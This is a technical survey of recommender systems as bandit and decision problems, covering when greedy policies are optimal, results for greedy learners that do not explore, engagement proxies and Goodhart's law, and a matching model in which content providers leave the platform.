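# Short-term proxy objectives and long-run welfare in recommendation: when greedy policies are optimal

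## Recommendation as a repeated choice problem

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as videos, news articles, products or job openings, from a large catalogue and shows them to individual users. In most such systems, a model estimates from past behaviour how likely a user is to click on, watch or buy each item, and the system shows the items with the highest estimates. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe this as the basic strategy behind both online shops' product displays and social-media timelines. They add that some methods learn to plan over many steps, but few production systems use them yet.

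Showing the item with the highest predicted reward is the best immediate choice. Under some conditions it is also the best choice in the long run, and much of the theory is about what those conditions are. They can fail when recommendations change who uses the platform, who supplies it or what users want. A separate problem is that the predicted quantity, usually some form of engagement, may be a bad measure of what users get out of the platform.

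### A video app choosing the next clip

When a clip ends in a short-video app, the app has to pick another. The information it has at that moment, such as the viewer's history, the time of day and the list of clips on offer, is the *context*. Each clip it could play is an *option* (the technical term is "arm" or "action"). After the clip has played, the app records a number, such as the minutes watched, called the *reward*. It observes the reward only for the clip it played, so it has no record of how long the viewer would have watched the alternatives. A *policy* is a rule for choosing which clip, or which mix of clips, to play in each context.

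Suppose there are two clips and two kinds of viewers in equal numbers. Sports fans watch the match highlights for 4 minutes on average and the cooking clip for 1. Home cooks watch the highlights for 2 minutes and the cooking clip for 3. Playing the highlights to everybody gives an average watch time of 3 minutes per play, while playing each viewer's favourite gives 3.5.

*Regret* is the reward lost compared with the best policy in a stated class. Showing everybody highlights has a regret of 0.5 minutes per play if the class includes policies that depend on the viewer. If the class contains only policies that treat all viewers alike, the regret is zero, because showing everybody cooking would earn only 2 minutes per play. A regret figure therefore means little without knowing the comparison class.

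### News articles at Yahoo

The standard mathematical version of this set-up is the *contextual bandit*. In each round, the system sees a context, picks one option and observes the reward of that option only. Its choice does not affect later contexts. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) did much to establish this framing in recommendation. The application was a panel on Yahoo's front page that displayed one article prominently, chosen from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour.

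Each visit was one trial. The context combined features of the visitor with features of the articles, and the reward was 1 if the visitor clicked on the highlighted article and 0 if not. An article's expected reward was thus its click-through rate. Over $T$ trials, with $a_t$ the article chosen at trial $t$ and $a_t^*$ the one with the highest expected reward, the regret was

$$R(T) = \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\Big] - \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\Big].$$

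Their algorithm, LinUCB, assumes that the expected reward of an article is a linear function of the features. It estimates the coefficients from past clicks and then attaches a margin of uncertainty to each estimate. The article with the highest sum of estimate and margin wins:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \Big( x_{t,a}^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x_{t,a}^\top A_a^{-1} x_{t,a}} \Big).$$

Here $x_{t,a}$ is the feature vector, $\hat\theta_a$ is the vector of estimated coefficients, and $\alpha$ sets how much uncertainty counts. The matrix $A_a$ grows each time article $a$ is shown, which shrinks the margin. An article with little data has a wide margin, so the algorithm sometimes tries it even if its estimated payoff is mediocre.

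Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on logged data instead of live visitors. In May 2009, Yahoo had served randomly chosen articles to a random slice of its traffic and logged the clicks. The team replayed this log and kept only the events where an algorithm picked the same article that the visitor had been shown. With $K$ articles in the pool, each event is kept with probability $1/K$. They proved that the kept events have the same distribution as events from a live run, provided the events are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

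The abstract gives the size of the data set as over 33 million events, while the body of the paper lists about 4.7 million events from 1 May for tuning and about 36 million from 3 to 9 May for evaluation. The main result is a 12.5% gain in clicks over a baseline called $\epsilon$-greedy. The better of two LinUCB versions reached 1.795 times the click-through rate of random choice, compared with 1.596 times for the baseline. The baseline ignores who the visitor is. It shows a random article with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise shows the article with the highest average click-through rate so far.

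Most of the 12.5% gain seems to come from using visitor features, since an $\epsilon$-greedy method with the same features gained 10.8%. The choice of exploration method mattered more when data were scarce. With only 1% of the log available for learning, the LinUCB version that shares information between articles gained 20.1% over the baseline, while its $\epsilon$-greedy counterpart gained 8.8%.

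### What the framing assumes

The contextual bandit is much simpler than a real platform, which limits what we can conclude from it. One simplification is that contexts arrive independently of past recommendations. Li and colleagues needed this for their replay method. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook by Aleksandrs Slivkins, makes a weaker assumption: an "oblivious adversary" may choose any sequence of contexts but cannot react to what the algorithm does. For the video app, this means that what it plays today doesn't affect who watches tomorrow or what mood they are in. The assumption is false if a run of match highlights makes the home cooks uninstall the app.

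Regret in this form also leaves out the effect of earlier choices on who returns. It compares the option chosen at each trial with the best option for the person who arrived. An app that plays every remaining viewer's favourite clip has zero regret, however many viewers its earlier choices drove away.

The framing also takes the items and their expected rewards as fixed, though only in a limited sense. The pool of items can change for reasons unrelated to the recommendations. Yahoo's editors added and removed articles all the time, and LinUCB handled this. Rewards can vary too, as long as the observed context, such as the season or the day of the week, explains the variation. The model rules out a pool that changes *because of* what the algorithm recommended, or a viewer who reacts differently to the same clip for reasons the context does not capture. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of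 this limitation in their conclusion, noting that user interests change over time and leaving the matter to future work.

The last assumption is that the observed reward is what matters. In the Yahoo problem, a click earns a reward of 1 whether or not the visitor was glad to have read the article. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), a companion paper, points out that choosing the article with the highest click-through rate is therefore the same as maximising the reward per trial.

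The first two assumptions seem like tolerable approximations for one panel on a front page, over one week, with editors choosing the articles. They seem much worse for a video platform whose creators decide what to make based on their view counts. Yet researchers went on to apply the same framing to such platforms. Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, write that the conventional formulation of recommendation follows Li and colleagues and treats both viewers and *providers* (whoever supplies the items) as static.

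### When a choice changes what comes next

The usual way to drop the assumption about contexts is a *Markov decision process*. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition function $tr(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. The state plays the role of the context, except that the action now helps to determine the next one. If $V(s)$ is the most reward the system can expect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, then

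$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} tr(s,a,s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the immediate reward, and the second is the value of the state the action leads to. In a contextual bandit, the second term is the same for every action, so maximising the first term alone is optimal.

*An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Brafman and Heckerman, 2013), first presented in 2002, before the Yahoo work, objected to treating recommendation as a prediction problem and proposed a Markov decision process instead. It describes an electronics shop that can suggest either a video camera, which the customer buys with probability 0.5, or a video recorder, which the customer buys with probability 0.6. Only camera buyers come back for accessories. Suppose each sale earns $100 and a camera buyer later brings in another $30 on average. Suggesting the recorder earns an expected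 0.6 × 100 = $60, while suggesting the camera earns 0.5 × 130 = $65. A rule based only on the first sale would suggest the recorder and earn $5 less per customer on average.

In Shani and colleagues' model, the state is the short list of items the customer chose most recently. A recommendation raises the probability of buying the recommended item by a constant factor and lowers the probabilities of buying the others. The paper assumes these effects but does not test them. Shani and colleagues evaluated only the part of the system that predicts purchases, because old sales records do not show how customers would have responded to different suggestions, and commercial sites were reluctant to let them try. The same obstacle recurs in most later work on long-run effects.

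Contextual bandits and Markov decision processes are both in current use, and the choice between them depends on the task. *Selecting User Histories to Generate LLM Users for Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (2025) uses a contextual bandit to select users' histories, on the grounds that each decision depends only on that user's features. *RecoMind* (2025) models a content feed as a Markov decision process in which an episode lasts until the user leaves the platform. This captures how one clip affects the next within a session, but not whether the user returns next week or whether the makers of the clips keep uploading. A Markov decision process accounts only for the later effects that its designer included in the state.

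### Two meanings of "greedy"

The word "greedy" has two meanings in this literature, and results about one are easy to misread as results about the other.

A *greedy policy* maximises the known or predicted reward of the current step and ignores later effects. Kiyohara and colleagues use "myopic-greedy" in this sense. The definition does not depend on uncertainty, so the video app could have perfect predictions of how long each viewer will watch each clip and still follow a greedy policy. Any failure would then come from what happens to viewers and creators afterwards.

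A *greedy learner* is an algorithm that always picks the option that looks best on its current estimates and never explores on purpose. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) use "greedy" this way in *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*. A greedy learner ignores the value of information, so it can fail even when nothing changes. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give the classic example in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, which can be adapted to the video app. Suppose viewers finish clip A with probability 0.6 and clip B with probability 0.5. The app plays each clip once, and by bad luck the viewer abandons A and finishes B, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A's average is now 0, while B's will always stay above 0 because B has one success on record. The app therefore plays B for ever, losing an average of 0.1 finished clips per play, and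 never discovers its mistake. The expected regret is thus at least 0.02 per play, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of plays.

An algorithm can learn a greedy policy without being a greedy learner. LinUCB is not a greedy learner because it explores deliberately, but the policy it aims to learn is greedy because it selects the article with the highest chance of an immediate click. Despite its name, the $\epsilon$-greedy baseline is not a greedy learner either, because it sometimes shows articles at random.

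### Three ways to lose sight of long-run welfare

*Long-run welfare* is the benefit users get over the whole period of interest. A system that maximises reward step by step can fail to maximise it because the system learns too little, as in the example of clips A and B. Exploration is the remedy in that case, but it requires some users to watch clips of uncertain value, and Raghavan and colleagues point out that the benefit goes mostly to later users.

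The system's choices can also change who uses the platform or what they want. Creators whose clips get no attention may stop making them, and viewers who would have liked those clips may then leave. More exploration of the usual kind does not help, because even an app with exact estimates of every viewer's current taste will still send all its traffic to current favourites unless its objective includes the effect on the future supply of clips.

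Finally, the reward may be a poor *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the thing that matters. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart put forward the idea in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four kinds.

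Minutes watched may be a fair guide to enjoyment among clips that nobody selected for viewing time. Once the app searches millions of clips for the ones people watch longest, it will also find clips that hold people for reasons other than enjoyment, such as waiting for an ending that never comes. Planning further ahead does not fix this, because a system that maximises minutes watched over a year instead of over the next clip still uses the same proxy. It may even get better at finding such clips.

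## Theory for fixed populations

Suppose a video app knows how long each kind of viewer watches each clip on average, and nothing it plays affects who opens the app next. The greedy policy is then optimal over a period of any length.

### Why the greedy policy is optimal when rewards are known

Let $x_t$ be the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the option the system picks, and $r(x,a)$ the known mean reward. Assume that the system's choices affect neither the distribution of the contexts $x_1,\dots,x_T$ nor the set of options on offer. Now take any policy at all, including one that plans ahead. At every step,

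$$r(x_t,a_t)\le \max_a r(x_t,a).$$

Adding up the steps and taking expectations gives

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,a_t)\Big]\le \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a r(x_t,a)\Big].$$

The right-hand side depends only on the contexts, so it is the same for every policy, and no policy can earn more. The greedy policy earns exactly this amount because it picks the maximum at each step.

The contexts need not be independent. The proof still holds if, for example, interest in football rises before a tournament and falls after it, as long as the recommendations do not cause the change.

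*Optimizing Patient Transitions to Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2022) reaches the same conclusion from the Bellman equation, the earlier equation for $V(s)$. The paper studies how to place hospital patients in nursing facilities. If placements do not affect which facilities have room later, only the immediate cost matters.

### Where the proof breaks

If actions change later contexts, the inequality still holds, but the upper limit on its right-hand side depends on the policy, because each policy produces its own contexts. The greedy policy reaches its own limit, but another policy may earn more.

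For example, suppose the app has one viewer and two evenings. Tonight it can play a cliffhanger, which the viewer watches for 5 minutes, or a recipe, which the viewer watches for 4. The viewer returns tomorrow with probability 0.5 after the cliffhanger and probability 1 after the recipe. A viewer who returns watches tomorrow's best clip for 4 minutes. The greedy policy plays the cliffhanger and gets an average of 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 minutes of total watch time, while starting with the recipe gets 4 + 4 = 8.

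Limited capacity violates a different assumption, that earlier choices do not affect which options remain. Suppose a job site has two applicants and two openings, X and Y, each for one person. Ana would succeed at X with probability 0.9 and at Y with probability 0.8. Ben would succeed at X with probability 0.8 and at Y with probability 0.1. If the site serves Ana first and chooses greedily, it sends her to X and Ben to Y, and the expected number of hires is 1.0. Sending Ana to Y and Ben to X gives 1.6. If the site instead recommends X to both because it is the best match for each, the expected number is at most 0.98.

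One remedy is to treat the whole assignment as a single action. If a fresh set of openings arrives every day regardless of what happened before, the proof applies again, and maximising each day's total is optimal. If a filled opening stays filled, even the best assignment for today can be a mistake. (Capacity limits of this kind come up again with the live experiments, one of which took place on a job platform.)

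The nursing-facility paper also contains an instance in which the greedy and optimal policies differ. It has two patient types and two facilities, which makes eight possible situations, and the policies agree in seven of them. They differ when a type 1 patient arrives and both facilities have room, where the greedy policy uses facility 1 and the optimal policy uses facility 2. The greedy policy can therefore make a mistake even when places are not short and there is the most choice.

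### Sobel's conditions

Some decision processes have simple solutions even though actions do change the state. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave three main conditions for this:

- The reward in each period is a term for the state plus a term for the action, $r(s,a)=L(s)+K(a)$.
- The next state depends on the action but not on the current state, so its probability is $p(s'\mid a)$.
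- The solution of a suitable one-period problem can be repeated for ever.

To see why these help, write out the total discounted reward and move each state's term back to the action that led to it:

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(L(s_t)+K(a_t)\big)\Big]=L(s_1)+\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}W(a_t)\Big],\qquad W(a)=K(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)L(s').$$

The first term on the right is fixed from the start. Everything else depends on $W$, which is a function of the action alone. The best plan is therefore to repeat the action with the highest $W$, provided it is always available.

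Sobel calls such a solution "myopic" because it comes from a one-period problem, but it can differ from the greedy policy. It maximises $W$, which includes the value of the next state, while the greedy policy maximises only $K$. Suppose rested viewers watch any clip for 4 minutes longer than tired ones. Clip A has $K=3$ minutes and leaves the viewer rested with probability 0.2, and clip B has $K=2$ minutes and leaves the viewer rested with probability 0.8. With $\gamma=0.9$, clip A has $W=3+0.9\times0.2\times4=3.72$ and clip B has $W=2+0.9\times0.8\times4=4.88$. Sobel's solution therefore always plays B, while the greedy policy always plays A.

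The original conditions are also slightly too weak to guarantee optimality. *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”* (Köchel, 1985) shows this by example and offers several ways to strengthen them so that the myopic solution is optimal from every initial state. The formula above suggests that the starting state can matter. If the action with the highest $W$ is not available there, the system must do something else first, and the one-period problem alone does not determine what. This problem does not arise if every action is available in every state.

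Sobel's conditions are sometimes useful in economics and operations research. He lists several models of oligopoly that satisfy them. An earlier paper, *Separable Markovian Decision Problems*, used much the same structure to simplify an inventory model. *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* later added more classes, with applications to revenue management and investment.

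They seem a poor fit for recommendation, though. With an additive reward, the difference in reward between two clips is the same for every viewer. In the earlier example, sports fans watched the highlights for 3 minutes longer than the cooking clip, while home cooks watched them for 1 minute less, which no additive formula can reproduce. The resulting policy has no personalisation. *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations* (2025) states that, for the long-run average reward, the optimal policy plays the same action in every state. *Sequential Stochastic Optimization in Separable Learning Environments* (2021) extends Sobel's result to problems with a hidden component, where the best action depends on the system's current belief about that component but still not on the observed state.

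Sobel's conditions allow actions to influence the future, but only with a very restricted reward function. They therefore do not generalise the proof for contexts that ignore past actions, which holds for any reward function.

### Unknown rewards: the option that never gets a second chance

We have assumed so far that the system knows the mean rewards. A greedy system that has to learn them can get stuck, as with clips A and B earlier. A slightly different example shows how large the loss can be.

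Suppose a steady option always pays 0.5, and a risky option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky option pays 0.1 more per step on average. The system tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4, the risky option pays 0 on its first trial. Its average is then 0, below the steady option's 0.5, so the system never tries it again. Expected regret is therefore at least about 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 per step, or 400 over 10,000 steps.

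The true figure is higher, because the risky option's average can still drop below 0.5 after a good first result, and the system then abandons it for good. If each success is a step up and each failure a step down, the average falls below 0.5 when this random walk first reaches −1, which eventually happens with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Long-run regret is therefore about 0.067 per step if the system plays the risky option whenever the averages are tied.

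More initial data makes the failure less likely but does not rule it out. If the system tries the risky option ten times before it starts choosing, the chance of four or fewer successes is about 17%. Regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps, but at a lower rate.

### When varied visitors replace exploration

In this example every step looks the same. A real platform has many different visitors, and an option that looks bad for most of them may look good for some. Those visitors keep generating data about it, even if the system never explores on purpose.

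*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) gives conditions under which a greedy learner does not need deliberate exploration. In the paper's model, each visitor has a vector of features $X$, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and each option $i$ has an unknown vector of coefficients $\beta_i$. The reward from option $i$ is $X^\top\beta_i$ plus noise. The greedy learner estimates each $\beta_i$ by ordinary least squares and picks the option with the highest estimated reward.

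Their central condition is *covariate diversity*. There must be a constant $\lambda_0>0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbf{E}\big[XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0 .$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, which measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u\ge0\}$ keeps only the visitors on one side of a plane through the origin. With two options, the learner splits its visitors along such a plane, where $u$ is the difference between the two estimated vectors. The condition means that, however wrong the estimates are, each option gets a share of the visitors, and these visitors differ enough for the learner to estimate all of the option's coefficients.

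Suppose the only feature is a taste score spread evenly between −1 and 1. Visitors on either side of zero each contribute 1/6 to the average squared score, so the condition holds with $\lambda_0=1/6$. If all scores lie between 0.5 and 1, the condition fails because no visitor has a negative score. A learner whose estimates are in the wrong order would then send every visitor to the same option.

For two options, Bastani and colleagues proved that the greedy learner's regret grows only like $\log T$. The argument runs roughly as follows:

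1. Each option receives at least a constant share of the visitors, whatever the current estimates.
2. The data on each option therefore accumulate in every direction at a rate proportional to $t$, and the errors in the estimates shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$.
3. The learner picks the wrong option only for visitors whose two expected rewards differ by less than about this error. The paper assumes that such near-ties are rare, so the probability of a mistake is also of order $1/\sqrt{t}$.
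4. A mistake costs at most about $1/\sqrt{t}$. Expected regret at step $t$ is the product of the probability and the cost, or about $1/t$, and these terms add up to about $\log T$.

No algorithm can achieve a slower rate of growth in this setting, so deliberate exploration would bring no improvement in the rate.

The result is restricted to two options, and as Bastani and colleagues note, its condition also rules out an intercept, meaning a baseline appeal that an option has for everybody. An intercept corresponds to a feature that equals 1 for every visitor. Choosing $u$ to point against that feature leaves no visitors on one side, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. Excluding intercepts is a serious limitation for recommendation, because some videos are better than others for nearly everyone. With an intercept or more than two options, Bastani and colleagues prove only a lower bound on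 the probability that the greedy learner succeeds. This bound rises with the amount of initial data and falls with the noise and the number of options.

Since a platform may not know whether its visitors are diverse enough, the same paper proposes a test, called Greedy-First. The system starts as a greedy learner. After an initial period of $t_0$ steps, it computes for each option the matrix

$$\hat\Sigma_{i,t}=\sum_{k\le t:\,a_k=i} X_kX_k^\top,$$

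which sums over the visitors who received option $i$. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of every such matrix is at least $\lambda_0t/4$, the system stays greedy. As soon as one falls below this threshold, the system switches permanently to an algorithm that explores.

Greedy-First keeps regret at order $\log T$ with or without covariate diversity, provided the exploring algorithm meets some standard assumptions of its own. If there are two options and diversity holds, the probability that the system never switches to the exploring algorithm approaches 1 as $t_0$ grows. In practice $\lambda_0$ is unknown, so Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it from the initial period.

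The test in this form would probably be of little use for a large catalogue. An option that is best for nobody always triggers the switch eventually, because any good algorithm must show it less and less often, until its data accumulate too slowly. Most catalogues contain many such items. Still, greedy learners do well on many real datasets (see the section on simulations), so they may work more often than the theorems imply.

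### Small random perturbations

*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) instead uses smoothed analysis, which adds a little random noise to the worst problem an adversary can construct. If the algorithm still does well, its failures depend on fine-tuned cases that are unlikely to arise by accident. In each round, the adversary picks a feature vector for each option, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then shifts every coordinate.

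The results depend on whether the options share their coefficients. If one vector $\beta$ determines the rewards of all options, every round gives information about all of them. The greedy learner then needs no initial data, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features.

If each option has its own vector, noise alone is not enough, because the learner may underestimate an option so badly that small shifts never make it look best. Kannan and colleagues show that the learner also needs a "warm start" of some observations per option. The number required does not grow with $T$ but grows as the noise shrinks. Without a sufficient warm start, regret on some simple problems grows in proportion to $T$ with constant probability. A new clip on a platform faces a similar problem if the system cannot infer its appeal from other clips.

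Raghavan and colleagues obtained a stronger result for shared coefficients, under extra assumptions. They draw the coefficient vector from a prior distribution and average the regret over that prior. Their learner updates its estimates in batches, which is common in practice because data reach the learning system with a delay. They proved that this learner matches any other algorithm on the same problem, up to factors that grow only as powers of $\log T$.

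The proof relies on using slightly noisy data to simulate experiments that the learner never ran. Suppose another algorithm would have tried an option whose features lie exactly halfway between those of two options the learner has already shown. The average of the two observed rewards has the right mean for the untried option but too little variance, which can be corrected by adding independent noise. With enough variation in a batch, the learner can simulate a reward for any option this way. After $t$ rounds, it therefore has at least as much information as the other algorithm would have after $t/Y$ rounds, where $Y$ is the batch size.

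Raghavan and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $T^{1/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for Kannan and colleagues. Over a million rounds, these are 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The better rate requires the noise to be independent across options. Raghavan and colleagues show that if the same random shift affects all options in a round, no algorithm can guarantee better than roughly $\sqrt{T}$, even with two options and two features.

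Ignoring constants and logarithms, Kannan and colleagues' upper bound on average regret per round is $\sqrt{d/T}/\sigma^2$. With $d=10$ and $\sigma=0.05$, this does not fall to 0.04 until $T$ reaches a billion. The learner may do much better than the bound, but the theorem does not show that a small amount of noise protects a platform over a realistic period.

Kannan and colleagues allow the adversary to react to the learner's past choices, so contexts can depend on earlier recommendations. But they compute regret on the contexts that actually occurred, so their guarantee doesn't account for the effect of a recommendation on later contexts. In the example with two evenings, playing the cliffhanger has no regret on either evening, although it makes the viewer less likely to return.

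### Exactly when a greedy learner succeeds

Diversity and noise are sufficient conditions. Slivkins and colleagues found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for problems with finitely many options, contexts and candidate reward functions. The true reward function $f^*$ belongs to a known class $\mathcal F$. At each step, the greedy learner fits a function in $\mathcal F$ to the data by least squares and plays the best option under that function.

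Without contexts, the condition is called *self-identifiability*. It requires every suboptimal option $a$ to be suboptimal under every function $f\in\mathcal F$ with $f(a)=f^*(a)$, where $f^*(a)$ is the option's true mean reward. A learner that knows the exact mean reward of a suboptimal option can therefore tell that the option is suboptimal.

If this fails, there is a *decoy*, a function in $\mathcal F$ that gives some suboptimal option its true value but makes that option the best. For example, the steady and risky options have true means of 0.5 and 0.6. If the system also considers means of 0.5 and 0.3 possible, that pair is a decoy because it gives the steady option its true value and makes it look best.

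The condition is sufficient because a greedy learner cannot play a bad option for long without learning its mean. With finitely many candidate functions, enough plays narrow this mean to a single value. Under every function that still fits the data, another option then has a higher mean, so the learner stops playing the bad one and regret grows only like $\log T$.

It is necessary because a decoy can trap the learner for ever. Suppose the learner starts with one observation of each option. By bad luck, the observations of the other options may resemble what the decoy predicts. The learner then picks the option that is best under the decoy. Each further play produces rewards that fit the decoy as well as the truth, so nothing contradicts it. Slivkins and colleagues proved that this happens with positive probability, which makes expected regret grow in proportion to $T$.

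When there are contexts, the same definitions apply to whole policies instead of single options. Knowing a bad policy's reward in every context must be enough to show that the policy is bad.

Two options whose means add up to a known number satisfy the condition. If that number is 1.1 and the steady option's mean is 0.5, the risky option's mean must be 0.6. Suppose the risky option again pays 0 on its first trial. A least-squares fit at first estimates the steady option's mean at 0.8 and the risky option's at 0.3. Each further payment of 0.5 from the steady option lowers its estimate and raises the risky option's. After the steady option's twelfth payment, the risky option has the higher estimate, and the system tries it again.

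Most problems with linear rewards and no contexts fail the condition. Suppose each clip either has music (+1) or does not (−1), and is either long (+1) or short (−1). The true coefficients are 0.75 for music and 0.25 for length, measured in minutes relative to some average. The best clip is long with music and scores 1.0, while a short clip with music scores 0.5. If the coefficients were instead 0.25 for music and −0.25 for length, the short clip with music would be the best one and would still score 0.5. A learner that settles on this second set of coefficients will play short clips with music forever, and their scores will always match its estimate. Slivkins and colleagues show that almost all problems of this type have such a decoy.

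Contexts can remove the decoys, which connects this result to covariate diversity. If the features of each option vary independently of the other options' features and cover every direction, then any policy reveals all the coefficients, and self-identifiability holds. If one option has a feature that no other option shares, such as its own baseline appeal, the learner can learn about that feature only by showing that option, and decoys can exist. They exist in almost all cases when the system assumes only that similar viewers react similarly to similar items. This assumption is weaker than linearity and often more plausible, so the theoretical successes of greedy learners depend heavily on a model that lets the system generalize to items it has not shown.

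Slivkins and colleagues also show that whenever self-identifiability holds, any algorithm achieves sublinear regret as long as it avoids options that the data have already shown to be bad. This makes the greedy learner's successes less impressive, because it succeeds only on problems that are easy in this sense.

"Failure" here means that regret grows linearly for some set of initial data, and the probability of getting stuck can be extremely small. In the proof, the guaranteed probability shrinks exponentially with the number of options and with the inverse square of the smallest difference between the decoy and the other candidate functions. With ten options and a smallest difference of 0.1, it could be of the order of $e^{-1000}$. A platform would never notice a risk that small, but it would easily notice the 40% chance in the example of the steady and risky options. The theorem determines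 whether regret is eventually linear, but not whether the loss is large enough to matter.

### A fixed environment

All of these theorems assume that the system's choices do not change the environment in the ways that matter for long-run welfare. The coefficients $\beta_i$ and the function $f^*$ stay the same when the system shows an item more often, and no item disappears because the system neglected it. Slivkins and colleagues extend their characterisation to repeated episodes in which actions affect later states. Their learner picks the best plan for a whole episode under its current model, so it ignores the value of gathering information but does not simply maximise immediate reward. But each episode starts afresh, and a bad episode does not reduce the number of users in the next one.

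The bandit results measure regret against the greedy policy with known rewards. If that policy drives creators away, a learner with low regret will drive them away too.

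## Theory for platforms that providers or users can leave

If creators with too few views give up, or viewers who see too many dull clips uninstall the app, the greedy policy can lose reward in every later period.

### Providers who need an audience

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models departures by providers. In each epoch, which could be a week or a month, users make requests and the system matches each request to a provider. The user's reward depends on how well the provider fits the request. Each provider $c$ leaves for good if its exposure over an epoch falls below its threshold $\nu_c$. Users never leave, no new users or providers arrive, and the system knows all the rewards and thresholds. Long-run welfare is the users' total utility per epoch, averaged over an infinite horizon. It excludes the providers' own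 benefit, so the platform supports a provider only for the sake of users.

Their main example has six viewers and three providers, A, B and C, each of whom needs two viewers per period. Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

| Viewer | Greedy, first period | Greedy, later periods | Alternative, every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: $2$ | A: $2$ | A: $2$ |
| 2 | A: $2$ | A: $2$ | A: $2$ |
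| 3 | A: $1+\varepsilon$ | A: $1+\varepsilon$ | B: $1-\varepsilon$ |
| 4 | B: $2$ | B: $2$ | B: $2$ |
| 5 | B: $1+\varepsilon$ | B: $1+\varepsilon$ | C: $1-\varepsilon$ |
| 6 | C: $2$ | B: $0$ | C: $2$ |
| Total | $10+2\varepsilon$ | $8+2\varepsilon$ | $10-2\varepsilon$ |

The greedy policy matches each viewer with their favourite provider. Provider C gets only viewer 6 and leaves, so viewer 6 is then matched with B and gets no value from it. The alternative policy moves viewer 5 from B to C. That would leave B one viewer short, so it also moves viewer 3 from A to B. Each provider then has two viewers, which is enough for all three to stay.

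With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the greedy policy earns 10.2 in the first period and 8.2 in each later period, while the alternative earns 9.8 in every period. The platform does not need much patience to prefer the alternative, which has the higher total after two periods ($20-4\varepsilon$ against $18+4\varepsilon$) as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

The total depends on which viewer moves. Sending viewer 3 directly to C would also keep all three providers, but the total would be only $9+\varepsilon$ because viewer 3 gets nothing from C.

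The greedy policy remains optimal in this model if every provider it uses reaches its threshold. Each user then gets the best possible match in every period, so no policy can do better. Providers who are nobody's favourite may leave without making any user worse off. The policy fails only when a provider is the favourite of some users, but too few for it to reach its threshold.

### From many periods to one

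Planning over infinitely many epochs has the same solution here as planning for one. Departed providers never return, so the set of remaining providers can only shrink, and it eventually stops changing. The platform is then in equilibrium, a state that stays the same under the policy. What the platform earned before then doesn't affect its average over infinitely many epochs. It therefore does best by choosing the best equilibrium and moving to it at once, matching users only with the providers it will keep.

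If each user makes one request per epoch, the problem is

$$\max_{x,y}\ \sum_{u}\sum_{c} x_{uc}\,r(u,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c x_{uc}=1,\quad x_{uc}\le y_c,\quad \sum_u x_{uc}\ge \nu_c\,y_c,\quad y_c\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $x_{uc}$ is the probability of matching user $u$ with provider $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 if the platform keeps provider $c$. The constraints require that every user gets a match, only kept providers get viewers, and each kept provider gets enough viewers.

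This reduction requires the number of requests to equal its expected value. That is a reasonable approximation for a platform with millions of users, but less so for a niche provider close to its threshold. The reduction also requires the platform to value present and future rewards equally. A platform that heavily discounts future rewards would prefer the greedy policy for its higher immediate reward, though with $\varepsilon=0.1$ it would have to value the next period at less than a fifth of the current one.

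### Why the matching problem is hard

Finding the best matching for a given set of providers is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Choosing the set is hard, since 50 providers allow more than $10^{15}$ sets. Mladenov and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every instance unless P = NP. They infer this from facility location, the problem of deciding where to open warehouses for a group of customers.

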